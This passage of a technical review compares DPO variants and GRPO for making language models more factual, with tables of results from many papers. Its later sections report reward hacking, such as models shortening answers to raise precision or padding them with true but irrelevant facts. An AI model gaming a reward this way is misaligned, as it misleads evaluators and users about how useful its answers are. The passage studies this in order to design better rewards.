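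|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Pretrained model with retrieval | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the retrieval answers | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FactScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, retrieval answers preferred to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The retrieval answers were much more accurate, yet DPO on them made the model far less accurate than it was before. Lin and colleagues think that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned.

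Suppose the preferred answer names Walter Burley Griffin as the winner of the competition to design Canberra, while the rejected answer mentions only that there was a competition. A model that has never come across Griffin will not reliably learn his name from one pair. But it can easily learn that answers with names are preferred, and it will then supply a name when a user asks about some other competition. The claim counts fit this explanation, since the trained model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 in the pretrained model's own answers and 35 in the retrieval answers.

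In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When the preferred answers came from prompts that included a reference document, the share of correct sentences fell from 49 to 39 percent and the model wrote more than twice as many sentences. They suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts is the cause, but neither experiment separates this from the effect of unfamiliar facts. Training on pairs of answers from another model, InternLM2 7B, raised the share of correct sentences to 59 percent, while pairs of Llama's own answers raised it to 78 percent.

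The principle also seems to hold without preference pairs. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning worked best on text the model itself generated, after a filter based on the model's internal knowledge removed doubtful claims.

Answers from stronger models may still be useful for other purposes. The Olmo 3 recipe uses them throughout and improved its models' scores on PopQA. But PopQA does not penalise false statements, so its scores would not show whether a model had learned to guess more.

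### Accuracy alongside helpfulness

Biographies are an easy case because accuracy is nearly all that matters. Lin and colleagues went on to train a general assistant, Llama 2 70B, which also has to write stories and give advice. Their method, FLAME, first uses the model to separate instructions that call for a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

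For factual instructions, the fine-tuning stage uses answers from the pretrained model instead of human-written ones, to avoid introducing unfamiliar facts. The DPO stage then mixes two sets of pairs. In one, the model's own ratings of helpfulness determine the preferred answer. In the other, which covers only factual instructions, the answer with the highest share of supported claims is preferred to the one with the lowest. Lin and colleagues discard a factual pair if its answers differ in helpfulness by more than 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

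The win rates below compare each model with the second one in the table, so that model's win rate is 50 percent by definition. The other columns are for biographies.

| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning, DPO on helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning, DPO on accuracy | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
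| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

DPO on helpfulness ratings added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones per biography, because the ratings favoured long, detailed answers. DPO on accuracy alone removed some errors but improved helpfulness less. FLAME kept the full gain in helpfulness and cut incorrect claims from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, though more than half of its claims were still wrong.

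### Learning only from the right sentences

A preference label applies to a whole answer, but most long answers mix true and false sentences. Ordinary DPO therefore also reinforces the errors in the preferred answer and suppresses the true statements in the rejected one.

Suppose two of the three sentences in the preferred answer are true, but only one of the three in the rejected answer is. The last column of the table gives each sentence's log-ratio of policy to reference model partway through training.

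| Answer | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Yes | 0.2 |
| Preferred | Parliament moved there in 1927. | Yes | 0.3 |
| Preferred | It moved there from Sydney. | No | 1.0 |
| Rejected | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No | −0.1 |
| Rejected | Parliament has always sat in Sydney. | No | −0.1 |
| Rejected | Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design Canberra. | Yes | −1.0 |

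With β = 1, the DPO margin is 1.5 − (−1.2) = 2.7, and most of it comes from making a false sentence more likely and a true one less likely. The loss is still only 0.07, so the pair looks almost fully learned.

Gu and colleagues leave those sentences out of the sum. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, their method uses

Mask-DPO margin = β × (sum of log-ratios of the true sentences in A) − β × (sum of log-ratios of the false sentences in B)

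and puts it into the usual loss. In the example, this margin is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, so the model still has a strong incentive to improve on the sentences that matter.

Gu and colleagues labelled the sentences with ANAH-v2, a model that specialises in detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). For each of 8,046 questions, they sampled several answers from Llama 3.1 8B and paired the one with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. The test questions covered topics that did not appear in training.

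| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Incorrect sentences (ANAH-v2) | Precision (ANAH-v2) | Precision (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO slightly reduced the number of correct sentences, while Mask-DPO increased it, as one would expect if the mask protects true statements in rejected answers. The size of the gain is less certain, because precision rose by 28 points when measured with ANAH-v2, which also supplied the training labels, but by only 6 points when measured with FactScore. Ordinary DPO accounted for about two-thirds of the ANAH-v2 gain.

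The variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions per topic. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave a precision of 69.0 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for three questions on each of 894 topics. Since the test topics were new, the model must have learned something more general than a list of facts.

Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model's knowledge rather than just making its existing good answers more frequent. Their evidence is that the best of 256 sampled answers scored 81.0 percent on average before training and 94.1 percent afterwards. But ANAH-v2 labelled the training data, picked the best answers and scored them, so the same result could arise if the model had only learned to produce answers that ANAH-v2 rates highly.

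### Correcting an existing preference dataset

Developers who already have a large preference dataset may prefer to repair its labels, which can favour confident answers over correct ones. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about Australia's capital. An annotator may choose a confident answer that describes Sydney as the country's "largest and most iconic city" over the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

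Their method, F-DPO, needs one extra label for each answer, factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. Then, for every pair with a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one, it demands a larger margin:

F-DPO loss = −log σ( margin − βλ )

All other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a very large λ of 100, which subtracts 10 from the margin when β = 0.1. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. With the subtraction, it starts at almost 1 and stays above 0.99 until the margin exceeds 5.4, by which point the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of exp(54). F-DPO thus largely removes DPO's tendency to train less on pairs the model has already learned, whereas Huang and colleagues propose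 a cap that does the opposite. If a label is wrong, the model keeps learning the error at nearly full weight.

The training data came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a language model created more hallucinated answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. In 20,000 of the final dataset's 45,000 pairs, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was hallucinated. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

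| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, although Gemma 2 2B was still worse than before training. Swapping labels and requiring a larger margin both helped. For Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary DPO gave 8.0 percent. Swapping labels alone lowered this to 3.6 percent, the larger margin alone lowered it to 3.2 percent, and the two together lowered it to 0.8 percent.

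However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, and its "factuality" score reflects more than factual accuracy. In one published example, the user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complies, and its answer scores 1 because it promotes illegal actions. The F-DPO model refuses and scores 9. The improvement may therefore come partly from refusing harmful requests more often.

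On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, the differences were small. Compared with the original models, F-DPO lowered the rate from 11.0 to 9.0 percent for Llama 3.2 1B but raised it from 1.7 to 3.0 percent for Qwen3 8B. The most convincing result is on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers and so needs no AI judge. Qwen2.5 14B chose the true answer 50.0 percent of the time before training, 47.2 percent after DPO and 58.5 percent after F-DPO.

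### Faithful summaries

Summarisation is a narrower problem, because the source text contains everything the model needs. A summary is faithful if the source supports each of its claims, whether or not the source is true.

Automatic measures of a summary's faithfulness to its source are easy to run but unreliable. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, therefore combined two. One compares the summary's meaning with the source's, and the other tests whether the source logically implies the summary. They kept a pair of summaries only if both measures favoured the same one, which removed 27 to 37 percent of pairs.

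They also made the two summaries in each pair nearly identical, for example by taking the two most probable outputs of the same search. If two summaries differ only in a name, the pair can't teach the model to favour a style instead of accuracy. BART, a small model that predates chat assistants, initially scored 61.9 on AlignScore, a separate measure of faithfulness, for one-sentence summaries of news articles. Training on near-identical pairs raised the score to 86.6, while training on pairs with little wording in common raised it only to 72.0.

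Newer models improved less. Llama 3.2 3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 82.5 to 83.2. Requiring both measures to agree generally helped, but in 5 of 16 comparisons it led to a lower score than using both measures and keeping the conflicting labels.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, avoided needing a fact-checker by creating the errors themselves. They used a reference summary as the preferred answer. To make the rejected answer, they replaced names and other details with false ones, then had a language model paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported details.

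The results varied with how heavily the summaries were altered. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the source supported a 0.73 share of claims after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on pairs with false details but no paraphrasing gave 0.71. Paraphrasing one sentence as well gave 0.77, but paraphrasing at least half of the sentences gave 0.71 again. A heavily altered summary probably differs from the original in so many ways that the model can tell them apart without attending to the facts. The differences in these scores are small, though, and the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04. DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrank to 0.02 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and disappeared at 3 billion.

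Artificial errors may also be the wrong ones to train on. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that errors generated from a list of common types do not resemble the errors language models make, which also vary by subject. A model trained on artificial errors could learn to avoid swapping names but still exaggerate or confuse the order of events.

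### When the fact-check is wrong

All automatic fact-checkers make mistakes, but random mistakes do limited harm if the two answers differ enough in accuracy. Suppose a checker gets each claim wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, and each answer contains ten claims. If nine claims are true in one answer and eight in the other, the checker ranks the worse answer higher 16 percent of the time and produces a tie 24 percent of the time. If nine are true in one and five in the other, it ranks the worse answer higher only about 0.5 percent of the time. It is therefore better to keep only pairs with a large difference in score than to do what Tian and colleagues did and use every pair.

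In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) relied on this to train Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays. Their checker was poor at judging single claims. Of the claims it flagged with high confidence as contradicting the patient's records, only 29 percent did, although this was well above the 8 percent rate among all claims. Liu and colleagues kept 1,513 pairs with a clear contrast, drawn from eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts. On average, the checker marked 0.5 claims as contradicted in the preferred summary and 4.8 in the rejected one.

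Measured with the same checker, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7 to 1.9 percent after training, a reduction of 82 percent. Measured with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training, it fell from 11.6 to 6.4 percent, a reduction of 45 percent. The difference suggests that much of the apparent gain came from fitting the model to the first checker. The rest seems to be real, because two experts who made 100 comparisons without knowing which model had written which summary judged the trained model more faithful 56 times and the original 18 times.

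Systematic mistakes don't average out this way. If the checker counts every claim missing from Wikipedia as false, the model learns to avoid true but less well-documented facts. If the checker accepts a common exaggeration, the model learns to repeat it. One remedy is to train the checker as well. *EAVer* (2026) did this with 794 preference pairs. Of these, 405 corrected the checker for accepting false claims and 389 for rejecting true ones. The two answers in each pair contain the same searches and evidence and differ only in their verdicts. Because the pairs correct mistakes in both directions, the checker can't do well on them just by becoming stricter.

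### Misconceptions and obscure facts

Confidence-based scoring systematically rewards misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. In the earlier example, the claim that Sydney is the capital scored 0.95. If the same model names Walter Burley Griffin as the winner of the design competition only 8 times out of 20, and no other name more often, the true claim about Griffin scores 0.40. An answer with the misconception is then preferred to an answer with the obscure fact, and DPO makes the misconception more likely. Asking the question 2,000 times instead of 20 would not correct this, because it would only measure the same confidence more precisely.

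This may partly explain why confidence labels did worse than Wikipedia labels in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Precision was 5 points lower on Llama 2 biographies and 8 points lower on medical answers. Confidence labels are still useful where no good reference text exists, but they can only make a model more consistent with what it already represents as true, which brings it closer to honesty than to truthfulness.

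### Shorter answers

Most of these methods rank answers by the share of their claims that are correct, so an answer can rank higher by leaving out doubtful claims. The table shows how the number of claims per biography changed in four experiments.

| Training | Correct claims, before and after | Incorrect claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia labels (Llama 2 7B) | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
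| Tian and colleagues, confidence labels (Llama 2 7B) | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, accuracy pairs only (Llama 2 70B) | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO (Llama 3.1 8B) | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |

In three of the four, the model lost correct facts as well as errors. This can be worthwhile. Mask-DPO removed more than three errors for every correct fact it lost. Lin and colleagues observed that FLAME gave shorter answers about obscure people, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew, but still wrote at length about famous ones. A model that omits only what it would have guessed is close to one that has learned to abstain, but precision alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has become vague about everything.

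Readers may also dislike what a model writes after it is trained for factual accuracy. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the overall quality of summaries written before and after their training, and it preferred the earlier ones in seven of eight comparisons. The trained models had left out details to reduce the risk of error.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this most directly, by building the amount of information into the score. Leaving aside penalties for repetition and for filler text, a summary's score is

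U = (supported claims) − 3 × (contradicted claims) − 0.5 × (claims the records don't address) + 0.25 × (total claims, up to 12)

Suppose a short summary makes two claims, both supported, and a longer one makes ten, of which nine are supported and one is contradicted. The short summary has higher precision (100 percent against 90), but the longer one has a higher U (8.5 against 2.5). Liu and colleagues discard any pair whose summaries differ by more than six claims, so this pair would not enter the training data. In a test on 1,000 patients from another dataset, the trained model made fewer contradicted claims than the original, while the total number of claims hardly changed.

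## Does online reinforcement learning improve factuality more than direct preference optimisation?

Online reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a fact-checking reward more than DPO does, but whether the answers improve depends on what the reward measures. If it measures only factual precision, online training tends to produce accurate but less useful answers. Online training has done better than DPO in published experiments where the reward also included coverage and relevance. However, an independent 2026 attempt to reproduce such gains found little benefit from either approach.

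### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO is normally an offline method, meaning that the developer collects the answers and labels before training and the dataset stays the same while the policy changes. If the policy starts making a mistake that appears in no pair, nothing in the loss corrects it, as with "Melbourne" in the earlier example of likelihood displacement.

In online training, the policy keeps generating new answers, and a reward model or fact-checker scores them. This can correct new mistakes that appear during training, but scoring every answer takes a lot of computation.

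Developers can also run DPO online by having a reward model label new answers from the current policy. A comparison between ordinary DPO and online reinforcement learning can therefore change the loss, the source of the answers and the reward at the same time.

### Why fresh samples can help without new labels

DPO and RLHF produce the same policy under ideal conditions, so it isn't obvious why online training should help when its reward model learns from the same preference pairs. Scoring new answers with that model adds no information about what the judges prefer.

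In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and the DPO loss for both. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human pairs picked the best and worst. All other settings were identical. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher.

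Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training helps. Additional samples don't seem to help simply by making optimisation easier, because nearly tripling the training set with more prompts made almost no difference. The benefit also doesn't seem to come from training reward models on more varied data, since a round of online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the answers came from one policy.

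The favoured explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one, so a simple reward model can be learned from fewer examples than a good policy can. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. If this is right, reinforcement learning's advantage should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Online training gained only about 1 point for two-word summaries. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary. These results support the explanation fairly well, although they all come from one kind of task.

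How easily a fact can be verified depends on the checker's access to sources. A checker with a search engine can verify who designed Canberra much more easily than a model can recall it. A reward model without sources would have to store the same facts as the policy, so it might have little advantage. A checker that consults sources also supplies new information about each new answer, which the reward model in the summarisation experiment could not do. This is a possible benefit of online training that the theory does not account for.

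### One GRPO step with four answers

Most of the experiments on factuality use GRPO as their online algorithm. Given a prompt for a short history of Canberra, for example, the policy might write four answers. A fact-checker then counts the claims in each answer and how many of them the evidence supports. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained their main model with a reward equal to the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. They added a bonus of 0.1 if a judging model preferred the answer to one from a reference model.

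| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Preferred by judge? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 19 | 84% | Yes | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| B | 7 of 9 | 78% | No | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| C | 1 of 1 | 100% | No | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| D | 4 of 9 | 44% | Yes | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The average reward is 0.65. Subtracting it from each answer's reward gives that answer's advantage. GRPO then adjusts the policy to make the tokens of answers A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely, in proportion to their advantages. It also applies the usual KL penalty. The updated policy writes four answers to the next prompt, and the process repeats.

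The group's average serves as the baseline that PPO usually needs a second network to estimate. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.17 here, so A's advantage becomes 1.51. Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with or without the division, the model learns nothing about which answer is better from a group in which all the answers have the same reward.

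Answer C contains no errors but gets a low reward because the formula adds 1 to the number of claims. The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also penalises short answers. An answer whose claims are all true needs 19 of them to reach a reward of 0.95.

### Meta's comparison of DPO and GRPO

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before giving long factual answers. Their full reward has three parts, for precision, detail and relevance:

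R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its only reward for detail came from the 1 in the denominator.

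The claim counts come from VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims and compares each one with web search results. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for online training. Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

They began with supervised fine-tuning. The original model generated ten answers, each with a chain of reasoning, to each of 3,000 prompts, and was then trained on the most precise answer to each prompt. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 further prompts and paired the two with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the lengths could differ by at most about 10 percent, which left 3,700 pairs. For GRPO, the policy generated four new answers to each prompt during training.

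The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the original model's.

| Model | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

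DPO and GRPO improved precision by almost exactly the same amount, and each was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. GRPO did better on the number of correct claims and especially on win rate. GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the DPO-trained model.

### How much is due to the reward?

The comparison is confounded because only GRPO had a reward for relevance. In the Canberra example, the DPO recipe would probably pair B with D, since A and C differ too much in length from the others. B would be the preferred answer because it is more precise, even though the judge ranked D above B. DPO would then train the model to write answers like B, with no signal that they are less helpful.

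Chen and colleagues also trained GRPO with parts of the reward missing, which helps to separate the effects.

| GRPO reward | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
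| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, GRPO's win rate was 43.5 percent, also below 50. The gap between DPO and the main GRPO model is 16.6 points, but it falls to 5.7 without the relevance bonus, so about two-thirds of it comes from the reward.

The remaining third isn't necessarily due to the algorithm either. GRPO's precision reward favours detailed answers because of the added 1, whereas the DPO pairs used plain precision and had a length limit. A fairer test would rank the DPO pairs by the full reward, or run DPO online, but Chen and colleagues did neither. They also didn't use human evaluation, so the results depend on VeriScore and GPT-4o.

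### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving its purpose. When the reward is factual precision, the simplest way to do this is to say less. Chen and colleagues' length limit for DPO pairs and the added 1 in their GRPO reward both discourage this.

The training algorithm can contribute to the pressure towards short answers. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so each token of a short, successful answer is reinforced more strongly than each token of a long one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that answers to reasoning problems became shorter and less complete as the KL penalty shrank, and attributed this to the averaging. Chen and colleagues' version of the loss sums the token losses instead.

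A reward for detail creates a different problem, because true statements count even if they don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could score very well on both precision and detail by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

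In the second row of the table above, adding a small reward for detail improved precision and increased the number of correct claims, yet the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. It fell because the model was adding general statements that were easy to get right but had little to do with the question. The relevance bonus reduces this, but a heavy weight on detail can still outweigh it, as in the last row.

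### Rewarding facts the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds coverage into the reward differently. For each prompt, the base model writes eight answers, a smaller model splits them into claims, and a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia. The important supported claims form a checklist of true facts that the model can state. Using only these facts avoids the problem Lin and colleagues found with FLAME, where training on unfamiliar facts led a model to invent more.

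During GRPO training, the reward combines three scores:

- recall, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly
- checklist precision, the share of checklist facts it gets right among those it either gets right or contradicts
- truthfulness, the average score that a small reward model gives to the answer's claims.

The reward model learns from the base model's supported and refuted claims, so training needs no web searches. Scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore (the fact-checker that Tian and colleagues used) when both run in parallel. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

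Li and colleagues tested DPO and GRPO with both FActScore and their own reward, which separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward better than Meta's experiment does. They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. LongFact and Factory are sets of prompts that call for long answers. The win rates are measured against the starting model.

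| Algorithm and reward | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7% | 0.40 | – | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 0.41 | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 0.41 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| DPO, knowledge consistency | 54.9% | 0.43 | 56.9% | 52.4% |
| GRPO, knowledge consistency | 55.7% | 0.67 | 79.3% | 66.5% |
| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.65 | 70.3% | 61.5% |

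With FActScore as the reward, switching from DPO to GRPO raised FActScore by 4.6 points but lowered the LongFact win rate by 17.6 points. With the knowledge-consistency reward, the same switch raised the win rate by 22.4 points. Online training optimised each reward more strongly than DPO did, so its effect on the win rate depended on the reward. This probably explains much of the disagreement between papers about which algorithm is better.

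The last row suggests that the checklist accounts for only part of the improvement, because rewarding the number of claims alongside FActScore achieved most of the same gain. The win rates may also partly reflect a preference for longer answers. When Li and colleagues trained from the base model with the truthfulness score as the only factual reward, FActScore reached 69.6 percent, but the win rate on Factory fell to 15.3 percent.

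### An all-or-nothing reward

Another approach is to remove partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If one of four answers passes, its advantage before scaling is 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer with an error doesn't raise its reward. However, a false claim still passes if the documents don't cover its subject. A very short answer can also easily get a reward of 1, so the method relies on the KL penalty to keep answers informative.

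They trained Qwen3 8B in three ways: with the all-or-nothing reward, with GRPO using VeriScore as the reward, and with DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore. On long answers, 66.9 percent of claims were wrong after DPO, 51.7 percent after GRPO with VeriScore and 45.8 percent with the all-or-nothing reward. The 15-point gap between the two methods that used VeriScore is better evidence for online training than Meta's experiment, where precision was nearly equal. However, GRPO with VeriScore lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a measure of general helpfulness, by 22.8 percent, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by only 1.4 percent.

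The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the original error rate as 76.2 percent in one place and 61.9 percent in another. If the lower figure is comparable with the others, DPO made the model less accurate.

### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) tried to reproduce the results of five published methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. FLAME and FactAlign use offline preference training, and the other three, including Meta's, use online reinforcement learning. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME did improve factual precision but, contrary to the published claim, it also reduced helpfulness. Its win rate against ordinary DPO was 37.7 percent, compared with the published 51.2 percent.

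Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and compared them on the same four benchmarks. No method was significantly better than the untrained model, with two exceptions on long answers. Online and offline training performed similarly, and neither changed the model much after the supervised fine-tuning stage. Meta's method lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 18 points.

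The reproduction doesn't refute Meta's result, because it used a tenth of the published amount of optimisation and trained only a small set of added parameters. With Meta's own evaluation method, precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent and the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A longer run might have done better, but the reproduction does show that the gains aren't easy to obtain with less training.

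The study also found that reward hacking persisted despite the relevance bonus. Of the biographies written by the model trained with Meta's method, 36 percent contained at least one claim that was true but irrelevant. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that give long answers. Changing any one of the evidence source, the AI judge or the number of claims that counts as full recall affected the scores more than any training method did. Differences of a few points between DPO and GRPO therefore mean little unless both were evaluated in exactly the same way.

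### Hallucination in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train such models with online reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Several reasoning models released up to 2025 made more false statements than comparable models without this training.

In Meta's tests, the reasoning model QwQ 32B had a precision of 38.3 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ's precision was lower partly because it said more, and it also stated more correct facts than Qwen2.5, while R1 stated fewer than V3.

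Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reported the same pattern on three other benchmarks, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. On one benchmark, where models choose which of two answers is correct, a small model trained to reason on R1's outputs scored 11.6 percent, although guessing would score about 50 percent. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different fault from getting facts wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

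Controlled training experiments give better evidence of a causal effect. *The Reasoning Trap* (Li, 2025) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call software tools that didn't exist or didn't suit the task, even when the training problems were purely mathematical. DPO reduced these errors but also made the models less useful. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes work in which fine-tuning or reinforcement learning alone tended to increase hallucination, while the two together could reduce it.

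One plausible cause is that the reward depends only on the final answer. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They also argue that training is unstable when correct answers are rare, that the search for correct answers keeps the model's outputs varied and so prone to error, and that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If every sampled answer is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model receives no correction, which explains why training might leave an error in place but not why it would create new ones.

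Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. Each sentence gets 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score conflicts with it. If an answer has an advantage of +0.5 but one of its sentences is false, the tokens in that sentence get −0.5. FSPO likewise encourages supported sentences in an unsuccessful answer.

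This method raised Qwen2.5 7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 58.4 percent, and its score on a mathematics test from 35.7 to 75.5 percent. The method also did better than GRPO with only the answer reward, and than GRPO with the sentence scores but no changes of sign. Li and Ng did not compare it with DPO. A model could hack this reward by filling its reasoning with true but irrelevant sentences.

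Reasoning does not have to make a model less factual. Meta's GRPO model, which reasons before it answers, was far more precise than the original. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of claims from the thinking version of GPT-5 were incorrect, compared with 9.6 percent for the main version and 12.7 percent for the earlier reasoning model o3. These models could browse the web, so the figures don't measure recall alone.

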